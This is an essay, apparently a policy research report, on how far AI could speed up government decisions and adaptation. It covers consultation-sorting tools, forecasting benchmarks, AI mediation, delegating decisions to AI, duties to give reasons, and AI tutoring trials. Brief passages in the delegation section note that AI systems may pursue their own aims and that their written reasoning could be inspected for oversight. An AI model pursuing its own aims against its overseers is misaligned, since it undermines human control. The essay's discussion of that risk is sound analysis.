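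The government later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to an independent review of the water industry, this time comparing its results with those of two groups of experts. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* emphasises that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because it could match either group. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult still did slightly better. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

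Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading the responses by hand would have taken one analyst more than ten years at the rate of about 400 a month given in the official estimate that Noveck cites.

Part of the saving came from checking less. Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts can't have read them all. The Scottish officials took a median of 23 seconds per answer, and at that speed 50,000 would take about 320 hours. The water review's staff read the responses from important stakeholders in full, which reduced the risk of missing a detailed technical argument. Other respondents who made an equally good point would have depended more on Consult to pick it up.

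Consult was worst at flagging points that its list of themes didn't cover. In the Scottish test it used the label "Other" 47 times, while officials used it 793 times. Some of the officials' uses were mistakes, but others marked points missing from the list. The officials later said that most of the missing themes were on a longer list that Consult had produced and then condensed, so keeping more of that list might solve much of the problem.

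Most of the disagreements had little effect on which themes looked most common. When officials corrected the assignments, a theme moved by about one place in the rankings on average. On one question, though, their corrections swapped the top two themes. This matters if ministers treat the ranking as a measure of public opinion, but even a corrected ranking isn't one, because people choose whether to respond.

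The government says that Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, but does not say by how much. The Scottish evaluators did not study timing, but the dates in their evaluation and a UK government press release suggest that sorting responses was not the main delay. The evaluation, dated 20 March 2025, already includes the officials' corrections. The Scottish Government announced a bill on 6 May, before it had published what the public told it. It planned to publish its response to the consultation by the end of June, which could be more than three months after the sorting.

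The government hopes that Consult will save 75,000 days of analysis a year across 600 consultations, or 125 days each. If five analysts would have shared those days, a typical consultation could finish roughly five weeks sooner at most. This assumes that nobody could work on other parts of the policy in the meantime.

### Forecasting what a policy will do

An AI forecasting system typically divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence, asks several models for a probability and combines their answers. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An official can ask an AI system the same question at any time.

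AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

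A direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus gives similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The choice of bot still matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

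Policymakers usually need causal forecasts, which estimate the difference that a policy itself makes. An ordinary forecast predicts how many people will die on the roads next year, while a conditional forecast predicts how many will die if the government lowers the speed limit. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because governments may lower limits when deaths are already rising. A year with a lower limit could then have more deaths than a year without one, even though the lower limit saved lives.

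*Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that a model can be very good at extending a trend in infections and still be little use for choosing a policy, because a new rule changes how people behave. A forecast of how a school closure will affect infections, for example, depends on an assumption about where the children will go instead.

Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Writing in November 2026, Alexander reported that the experts he consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was then preparing a new test.

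Causal forecasts are hard to score because a government either lowers a speed limit or doesn't, and nobody sees the alternative. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid this problem by using the strategy game Freeciv. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and let the game continue. They can then compare a model's forecast with what happens in the changed game. They have tried only two such changes and describe this part of the work as a demonstration.

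Lee and colleagues also cite a test in which a model forecast the treasuries of civilisations in a game. For each treasury, the model gave a level that it thought the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. On the longest forecasts, about half of the treasuries fell below that level. A finance ministry that trusted similar forecasts would badly underestimate its chance of running out of money, though the game is much simpler than an economy and the error may not carry over.

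The best evidence so far comes from experiments in economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked the models to predict each effect without searching the web. Vivalt compared the predictions with results published after the models' training data ended, to keep the models from remembering the findings.

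The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on a test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably good, with wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

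The errors were small partly because the effects were small. Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Taking square roots, the typical effect was about 0.20 standard deviations and Astra's typical error was about 0.15. Some of this error came from random noise in the trials, and for studies where Vivalt could remove that noise, the typical error was about 0.12. Astra can therefore help an official choose which of several tutoring schemes to try first, but it could easily misjudge whether a particular scheme is worth its cost.

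Forecasts like these could reduce the time governments spend waiting for pilots. A ministry with ten ideas for improving school attendance can seldom test them all, but it could use AI to rank them and then test the top two. Vivalt suggests that the forecasts will be most useful where there is no trial evidence, because there they only have to be better than a human guess. However, the effects of a national policy may be harder to predict than the results of a trial, because a national policy can change prices, politics and the behaviour of people outside the programme.

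AI policy itself may be the hardest subject to forecast. Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. A legislature that used the same forecasters to decide how urgently it needed an AI law might well start too late.

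### Finding statements that a group can agree on

Even with forecasts of what a policy might do, people may still disagree about whether to adopt it. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help with such disagreements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

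The system works with small groups, usually of about five people. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the statements that do best. Members then criticise the winning statement, the first model revises it, and the members choose between the versions.

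More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also moved about eight percentage points closer together on average. The main results held up in an online citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

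These results concern the quality of the statements and the degree of agreement. The system could save a mediator's time, especially with hundreds of groups meeting at once, but participants still need time to write, read and think. No government decision depended on the discussions, so the experiments could not show whether mediation leads to faster decisions. The system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a false belief.

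*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay by several of the same researchers, considers how such tools could let many more people take part in serious discussion. It presents this as a possibility that needs more research.

Participants in an experiment also give up nothing by agreeing. Five strangers may agree that childcare should be cheaper for parents on low incomes, but finance ministers from five regions would also have to agree on who pays for it. AI mediation could still help by showing the ministers that they disagree only about money, so they need not spend months debating whether childcare is worth supporting.

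### Better first decisions

The strongest case for decision support is that better analysis can save time by making a decision less likely to need correcting, even if the first decision comes no sooner. In an invented example, a law takes 24 months to pass and has a 40% chance of needing an amendment that takes another 12. On average, a working law arrives after 28.8 months. If AI-assisted analysis delays passage by a month but halves the chance of needing the amendment, the average falls to 27.4 months.

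AI could also let officials consider options they would otherwise have no time to study. Noveck told Congress that its committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at its three main research and audit agencies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. An understaffed committee may compare a bill only with doing nothing, because it doesn't have time to examine six alternatives. With AI, it could get a first analysis of all six in a day and have its experts study the two that look best.

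RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes a hypothetical county that is considering low-income housing on its east side. AI combines housing, health and environmental plans and finds that the site also needs flood protection and that some families need transitional housing first. Residents then point out that the estimates missed many domestic workers, and AI revises its recommendations. If the county had found the flood risk after construction, it might have spent years correcting the mistake.

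RAND presents this as a proposal, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The evaluations of Copilot, Consult and the CRS summaries did not follow decisions long enough to determine whether governments had to revise them less often. Vivalt's results make it plausible that AI could help officials avoid some ineffective policies, but nobody has yet shown this in a government.

Even very good analysis may not help resolve a dispute. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* describes a test of ChatGPT and Grok on a bill to reform how the US Defense Department buys weapons and services. A panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee found the summaries and historical comparisons helpful. The models were less successful at analyzing the interests of the groups involved. Newer models may be better at this, but a company that would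 lose a contract under the reform would still have good reason to oppose it.

Analysis is more likely to settle a dispute when people disagree about facts. If two parties both want fewer road deaths and differ only on whether a lower speed limit would help, a forecast they both trust could end the argument. But a party that dislikes the answer can easily ask a different model or change the question, so both sides would probably have to agree on the model and the question before seeing the result.

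### Advice that nobody checks

AI decision support saves the most time when officials accept its output without checking it, which is also when errors are most likely to get through. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment summary to the House Rules Committee that contained the words "Claude responded". Someone had apparently copied the chatbot's answer without reading it closely. This mistake was harmless and easy to see, but a wrong figure in a cost estimate would be harder to notice and could do harm.

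Users often don't know how many errors they miss. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial, 22% of diary writers reported that Copilot had presented false or misleading information as fact, while 43% said it had not. Some of the 43% may have missed such errors, and others may have used Copilot only for simple tasks on which it made none.

Users reported that checking was quicker with Copilot for about half of their emails, but slower for 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. Officials can check an email at once because they know what it is supposed to say. They most need help with briefings on unfamiliar subjects, which are much harder to check.

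AI advice could also narrow the choices that officials consider, as Calo warned about drafting. The George Mason panel thought staff might come to favour small adjustments over bold reforms. This would weaken the argument that AI lets governments study more options. A committee could reduce the risk by asking for alternatives that differ in specific ways, such as one that relies on taxes, one on regulation and one that repeals the existing programme.

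Officials can save time safely if they know where the errors are likely to be. In the Scottish consultation, most corrections involved a few themes. On one question, a single theme accounted for more than half of the labels officials removed. Checking a sample early would have revealed the problem, and staff could have rewritten that theme's description before the tool applied it to all the responses. Vivalt's finding about uncertainty could help in the same way, because a ministry can send the forecasts with the widest ranges to its own economists first. The officials who tested Consult wanted to start checking only a share of responses, but said they first needed more confidence in the tool.

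## Delays that serve a purpose, and handing decisions to AI

The fourth premise is that institutions can cut the remaining delays without losing the benefits those delays provide. AI can safely shorten a useful delay only if it provides the same benefit sooner.

### What waiting achieves

A gap between publishing a rule and enforcing it gives people time to learn what it requires and to comply. AI could speed up the learning. A bakery owner's software could read a new hygiene rule on the day it appears and list what she has to change. This would ease the worry that AI might produce rules faster than people can learn them, at least for people whose software gets the answer right. But she would still need four months' notice if ordering and installing a new extractor hood takes that long.

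Comment periods let people tell officials what a proposal has missed. AI can help a resident write an objection in an hour instead of a weekend, but she first has to hear about the proposal, and some evidence takes time to gather. If she thinks a flight path will disturb nesting birds, she may have to wait until nesting season to collect evidence.

Objections can work quickly when the people affected are organised and ministers are listening. *Coronavirus Bill* (2020), in the UK Parliament's official record, Hansard, shows that the government proposed changes to an emergency bill within four days of introducing it. Muslim and Jewish groups had feared that the authorities would cremate people against their religion, and the government wanted to prevent that. People without such groups to speak for them might have missed their chance to object. Governments could use AI to find and contact them,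 and a 30-day comment period might then reach more people than a 60-day one does now.

Parties also need time to form a coalition behind a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in their Forethought paper that AI could make some deals easier to find. A party often hides what it would accept, because revealing it would weaken its position. AI negotiators could share this information, report only the deal they reach and delete everything else. The parties would have to trust the software, and their leaders would still have to persuade members who had no part in the negotiation.

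Another reason to wait is that legislators may be acting on fear or anger that will soon pass. AI can catch drafting errors that people make in a hurry, but a policy that people will regret is still a bad law even if it is well drafted. AI also can't make a frightened public calm down sooner. Instead of waiting, legislators can pass a law quickly and set it to expire, so that they reconsider it later.

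Elections let voters remove leaders, and the years between elections give a government time to produce results that voters can judge. A country could hold elections more often, perhaps with AI helping people follow the issues, but leaders would then face voters before most of their policies had taken effect.

Governments also wait to see how one rule works before they make the next. AI can help them notice a rule's effects sooner. A weekly analysis of hospital records, for example, might reveal a harmful side effect months before an annual report would. However, AI can't make the effects themselves happen sooner, and it may take decades to see whether people retire with enough money after a change to pension rules. AI forecasts could replace some of the waiting, but they are still too imprecise to replace most trials.

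### The political-will objection

Legislatures can already move very fast when they want to. On Saturday 12 April 2025, the UK government asked Parliament for powers to keep British Steel's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe running, because the company's Chinese owners might have shut them down. LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025) reports that both Houses passed the law that day without opposition.

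Cases like this suggest that when laws are slow, it is usually because politicians disagree or care more about something else, since people can write and pass a law within days when they agree. If so, faster drafting with AI would make little difference.

The steel law was only five pages long, so it is a weak test of how much labour matters. The Coronavirus Act 2020, at 347 pages, is a better test, and Parliament passed it more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The dates below come from an early draft of the bill, *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2020); a Cabinet Secretariat note setting out the government's plan, *Covid-19* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020); and an account of the parliamentary stages, *An extraordinary Act of Parliament* (Zander, 2020).

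| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | Officials prepare a standby bill for a severe flu pandemic |
| 21 January 2020 | Date on a draft of the flu bill |
| 9 March | Officials are adapting the flu bill for Covid-19 and aim to make it law by 31 March |
| 19 March | The government introduces the bill in the House of Commons |
| 23 March | The Commons completes all its stages |
| 24 March | The House of Lords holds its first debate |
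| 25 March | The Lords finish and the bill becomes law |

Parliament took six days and sat on only four of them. At METR's latest rate, AI capability doubles about every 110 days, so a legislature that always worked this fast would easily keep up.

The bill passed in those six days because it had wide agreement. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had approved it, and Health Secretary Matt Hancock told MPs that it included ideas from all parties. But the drafting took much longer. According to Hansard, Hancock said that officials had started from the flu plan and worked on the bill for three months "at incredible pace". The case therefore supports only half of the objection, since the 347-page bill needed that earlier drafting as well as agreement.

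Officials had written a flu bill because a flu pandemic was an obvious danger. With AI drafting tools, they could keep bills ready for many less obvious emergencies, such as AI agents attacking hospital computers, and revise them as the technology changes. Ministers would still have to decide what each bill should do.

Emergency laws are also an unusual sample. They pass quickly because nearly everyone already agrees, and because Parliament puts other business aside. It can't do that for every bill, since forty emergency bills would still have to wait for one another.

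### What fast laws give up

Both British laws gave ministers wide powers after little debate, but Parliament kept more control over them in 2020. The Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020* explains that most of the Act would expire after two years. Ministers had to report on how they used it every two months, and MPs were to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers.

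The steel law lets ministers give orders to a steel company without Parliament's approval, and makes disobeying those orders a crime. The government published the bill less than two hours before the debates began, according to Ghazi in *Anything but Ironclad*. Members of the Lords proposed four safeguards, including an expiry date and regular reports. After a minister promised to keep Parliament informed, none of the four came to a vote, and the law passed without an expiry date.

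Speed also makes it harder to tell which powers a government needs. In England and Wales, ministers imposed lockdowns under a 1984 public health law and never used the new Act's powers to close businesses or ban gatherings. Having those powers in reserve may still have been sensible, because nobody knew in March 2020 how bad the pandemic would become.

AI could have made these debates better informed without making them longer. In the two hours before the steel debate, a legislator could have asked a model to list every power in the bill that lacked a time limit and draft an amendment for each. But members of the Lords found these gaps without AI. They lacked the time, or perhaps the determination, to insist on closing them.

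### Why urgency may be missing

The reply to the objection about political will is that it can depend on information. Legislators may do nothing because they can't tell how serious a problem is or which solution would work, or because they expect that finding a deal would take more time than they can spare. Better forecasts, clearer options and AI negotiators could change this.

The Covid law gives some support to the reply. Fifty-eight days passed between the date on the draft flu bill and the introduction of the Coronavirus Bill. As late as 9 March, Hammond and Sweeney wrote that a pandemic looked increasingly likely but was not yet fully certain. A forecast that ministers trusted in January might have brought the bill forward by several weeks. Officials also relied on a forecast to set their target date, since they wanted the law in place before infections peaked. An expected harm can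 therefore create urgency before most of it has happened.

This is harder when a danger grows gradually and there is no obvious day to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" that marks the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A legislature could tie a standby bill to a trigger like this. It would have to define the trigger carefully, because companies that expect to lose from the bill would argue that the trigger hadn't been met.

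The reply holds for legislators who would act if they knew more, but not for a party that understands the options and prefers current law. An AI negotiator may find a trade that the party would accept, such as a later start date or compensation for its region. If no such trade exists, the others have to outvote the party, wait for an election or let someone else decide.

### Delegation to AI

Delegation means letting an AI system take a step or make a decision that a person used to handle. It is the strongest form of compression because it removes the wait for the person as well as the person's work.

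*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (September 2025), by Nicholas Caputo of the University of Oxford, compares AI systems with the government agencies to which legislatures have long delegated decisions. An agency usually understands its field better than the legislature that created it or the courts that review it, and it may start to pursue its own aims. AI systems pose the same two problems, so Caputo looks to the law on agencies for ways to manage them.

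In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it hands over a very important question. Agencies must consult the public and give their true reasons. Courts often can't judge whether a technical decision is right, but they can check that the agency considered the evidence and followed the procedure.

Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. For example, an AI developer has to decide how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. An AI system could research the question and propose a threshold, and a person accountable for the decision would accept or reject it. People might keep closer control over the most critical risk thresholds and over military uses of autonomous AI, where lives are at stake.

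The comparison shows that people can oversee experts whose work they don't fully understand, but it gives less reason to hope for faster decisions. An important US regulation takes about 2.5 years even after Congress has delegated the authority to write it, partly because of the safeguards that Caputo admires. An AI system that gave the public 60 days to comment and sent every decision to an official would still have those delays. Caputo presents the analysis as preliminary and focuses mainly on making delegation safe rather than fast.

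AI might be easier to oversee than an agency in one respect. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings or read the reasoning it writes down before it answers, but they can't inspect an official's thinking this way. These methods are still unreliable, but if they improve, a quick technical check could replace some of the slow procedures that legislatures use because they can't see why an agency acted.

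The EU's threshold for general-purpose AI models shows how much time legislators might save through limited delegation. If AI cut the Commission's analysis for a change to the threshold to a day, the three months that the Parliament and Council have to object would be nearly the whole process. AI capability would go through about 0.8 of a doubling in those three months. Legislators could avoid this wait by letting the change take effect immediately and cancelling it later if they objected.

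That reform would shorten the wait just as much if a human expert chose the number. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow proposes permanent expert bodies that make rapid technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to audit. A legislature that wants faster decisions can therefore get much of the benefit by delegating to people, and use AI only to help them.

### Decisions that can't wait for better AI

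Governments could also leave hard problems until they have aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and reliably does what they intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than people can, a large manual search today would add little. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, because they expect it to arrive late in a period of rapid progress.

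Other problems will arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. People could not then rely on more capable AI to restore democracy, since the same group would probably control it.

Some opportunities also disappear while people wait. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one went almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Training officials and choosing leaders can also take years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen by voters or company boards long before.

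The clearest example is a deal to share power. The United States and China could agree that whichever develops superintelligence first will leave the other with 20% of the resources. A country would usually prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of winning everything, even though the two are equal on average. But the deal appeals to both countries only while neither knows who will win, because afterwards the winner has no reason to sign, however good its AI negotiators are.

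Sometimes the best decision today is to postpone a larger one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people could later use superintelligence to help decide how to govern space. But today's institutions would have to negotiate that agreement at their current speed.

This argument assumes very rapid progress. If AI advances more gradually, governments will have more chances to correct early decisions. Either way, AI can't speed up decisions that have to be made before it is good enough to help.

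### The duty to give reasons

US courts have required agencies to make reasoned decisions for over a century, according to *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026). In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider.

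Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI in Government* explains that agencies might want AI to do this work because they need long, detailed justifications, which language models can produce almost instantly. But writing a justification is supposed to make officials think. If an official spends two months trying to justify a rule and can't, the agency may drop it. A model that can write a plausible case for any rule in a minute removes that check, even though the finished document may look the same.

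The reasons in the document may also differ from whatever produced the decision. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) compares this to pretext, where an agency hides its real motive. An official who asks a model to choose a policy can't see exactly what influenced the choice, so they can't be sure it depended only on factors Congress allows.

In *AI-Generated Regulations*, Raso (2025) compared a Department of Transportation rule with an AI-written version. The AI's recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on the strength of their evidence. Its explanations were also thin. Current models would write fuller ones, but this could make a bad reason harder to spot.

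Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that agencies would probably break the law if they approved AI-written rules without really reviewing them. They think an agency must at least explain why it chose a model, how it prompted the model and how it checked the results. Their extreme case is the DOGE plan for mass deregulation, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that rate, an official would get through the 164,000 comments on the federal grant rules in 27 minutes. They acknowledge that agencies may never go this far.

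In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese is more open to letting AI make decisions. ChatGPT will readily recommend lowering the US limit for ozone in the air from 70 parts per billion to 60, but the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. It would have to study the health evidence and compare alternatives, much as it does now. However, if an agency can show that an AI tool outperforms people at a task, using the tool would probably be lawful, and deliberately refusing to use it could be arbitrary.

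Agencies can show this most easily for tasks they repeat. An agency that inspects thousands of factories can compare the violations that AI and human inspectors predict with those it finds. It can't do the same for a national ozone limit, because it sets only one. US law therefore leaves the most room for AI in routine decisions and the least in large, new ones, which are often the kind a new technology requires.

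### A court ruling on reasons written by ChatGPT

A US court has ruled that a mass cancellation of grants that used AI-written reasons was unlawful. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholars and writers, and asked whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion, with a brief explanation. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports.

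On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw them. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, the Miami Herald reports. The government had called ChatGPT an intermediary step, but according to the SDNY Blog, the judge rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

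McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* adds that Congress had never given DOGE the power to make them. AI was a lesser legal problem, and people who cancelled the same grants for the same reasons without it would probably have lost too. But the ruling makes it hard for officials to avoid responsibility by handing their reasoning to a chatbot.

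### Public resistance

Delegating decisions to AI requires public consent even when it is lawful, and some politicians want to limit it. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026. The amendment would prohibit AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking but would not ban AI drafting outright. Lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws.

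Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve the amendment before voters could decide on it. Krell chose this slow route partly to make voters discuss what role AI should have.

A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation, but Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether it had. Ryan Calo, the law professor who warned that AI drafting could favour past practice, told NPR that such a ban must be precise about what it prohibits and for whom. If the ban were vague, a company that disliked a law could challenge it by demanding its sponsor's chat records. The amendment might then slow lawmaking even for legislators who used AI only for research.

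Calo also sees a danger in using AI too much, because lawmakers who depend on it may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese worries that they could stop thinking problems through and let the software decide. But he also told NPR that AI might reduce human error and prejudice in lawmaking. Human lawmakers have biases too, although people may feel uneasy about laws that come from a machine. Banning AI would not make lawmakers write their own bills, since they often rely on staff to write them or adopt text from lobbyists with few changes.

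South Korea had a similar argument in October 2026, though no decision was delegated to AI. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two law enforcement agencies to attend cabinet meetings. Opponents said this would threaten the independence of agencies that might have to investigate the president or the government. Lee responded with a post headed "I asked Gemini", sharing the chatbot's answer that excluding the agency heads would contradict the law on government organisation.

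Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that opposition politicians attacked Lee for relying on AI and then posted their own Gemini answers. One said Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The legislator Lee Jun-seok asked why the country should not just replace the president with Gemini. The president's office replied that he had used it only to check facts about the law.

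The answers didn't necessarily conflict, because the law can place an agency under the president's authority while the agency head's presence at cabinet meetings still makes investigations look less independent. Gemini could help with the legal question, but the politicians were arguing about how much independence mattered. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, also cites researchers who point out that chatbots can give different answers to the same question, which makes them poorly suited to settling disputes.

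The backlash is weak evidence about public opinion, because most of the critics Yi names were Lee's political opponents. But it shows that citing AI can start a dispute about the AI without settling the original one. A government that let AI make the decision would probably face stronger objections.

### Which delays could shrink

| Delay | What could shorten it |
|---|---|
| Learning about a rule, writing objections, searching for a compromise, analysing results | AI tools, if the people affected can use them |
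| Waiting for approval, or for the consent of a party that can block the decision | Changing who decides, by giving the power to fewer people, an expert body or AI |
| Letting a panic pass, judging leaders at elections, seeing a rule's real effects | Nothing that would preserve the purpose |

Shortening the delays in the middle row could matter more than any drafting tool. Public comment and White House review limit the speedup of an important US regulation to about 3.8 times, even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI helped officials reach the affected public in 30 days instead of 60, and the White House limited each of its two reviews to 30 days instead of 90, these steps would take 90 days instead of 240, and the limit would rise to about 10 times.

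Under a less generous assumption, that AI can eliminate only half of the time the rule spends inside the agency, the shorter steps raise the speedup from about 1.6 to 2.1. A president could make both changes by executive order, without Congress. But shorter reviews would give other departments less influence over rules, so they would have good reason to resist.

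## Education and adaptation outside government

People have to learn new skills, and schools and firms have to change how they work, so governments can't do all of a society's adapting. Under the first premise, AI can compress these changes, like any lagging process, only if it can do most of the time-consuming work.

Adaptation outside government happens on three timescales. One person usually takes weeks or months to learn a skill. A school or firm often takes a year or more to change what it teaches or does. It can take decades for most workers to have a new skill if that depends on young people replacing those who retire. An AI tutor directly affects only the time one person takes to learn.

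### How fast one person learns

Students in a Harvard physics course learned more from an AI tutor than in class, and in less time. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared the two over two weeks in autumn 2023. Each of the 194 students took one lesson in class and another with the tutor. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback, so the comparison was with good teaching. The median time was 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 minutes in class.

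Counting only the time saved, this is a speedup of about 1.2, and the extra learning makes it larger. But two lessons aren't enough to show whether students would learn faster over a whole course or remember the material a year later. The tutor also relied on an expert's preparation. According to KQED, its instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class.

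In a Turkish trial, by contrast, AI help left some students worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised maths. One group used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, another used a GPT-4 tutor that included guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

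| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with the control group | Exam score, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Neither version made students learn faster, although both made it look as if they had. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* notes that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

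The boldest claim about speed comes from Nigeria. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City. It offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, in which pairs of students worked with Microsoft Copilot while a teacher supervised. Students who won a place by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. The researchers equate the programme's gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, although students attended for only about 13 hours on average.

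This doesn't show that AI sped up learning by the same amount. Students in the control group got no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of 13 more hours of supervised English. The comparison with years of schooling also depends on how little students in similar schools usually learn in a year. The final test was never taken by 36% of students offered a place and 50% of the control group. The effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations when the researchers left out the largest school.

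There are also reasons to take the result seriously. The students offered a place did better on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material. Some students in the control group got into the sessions anyway, which would make the measured effect too small. *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, a World Bank paper by members of the team, acknowledges that the study can't isolate the chatbot's contribution, but points out that other tutoring programmes in the region, often with more teaching time, tend to achieve much less.

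### Explanations, practice and finished answers

A student has learned a skill when they can use it later without help. Practice builds the skill because the student has to recall a method, try it and find out where it went wrong. If a chatbot supplies the finished answer, the student completes the homework but skips that practice. The student can instead use an explanation to take the next step alone.

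In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of research on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and most of these were randomised trials. AI seemed to help more when students used it to understand material than when they had it produce work for them, but neither use improved learning consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that almost all of the promising uses came with caveats.

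One study in the review examined an online maths platform before and after ChatGPT appeared. Students could paste text problems into a chatbot more easily than problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. In another study, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it.

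Making a chatbot withhold answers does not reliably help students learn. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation later scored higher than those who first got encouragement and hints. Hints seemed to work better in a Turkish trial, but the tutor used there also included guidance from teachers, which may have mattered more.

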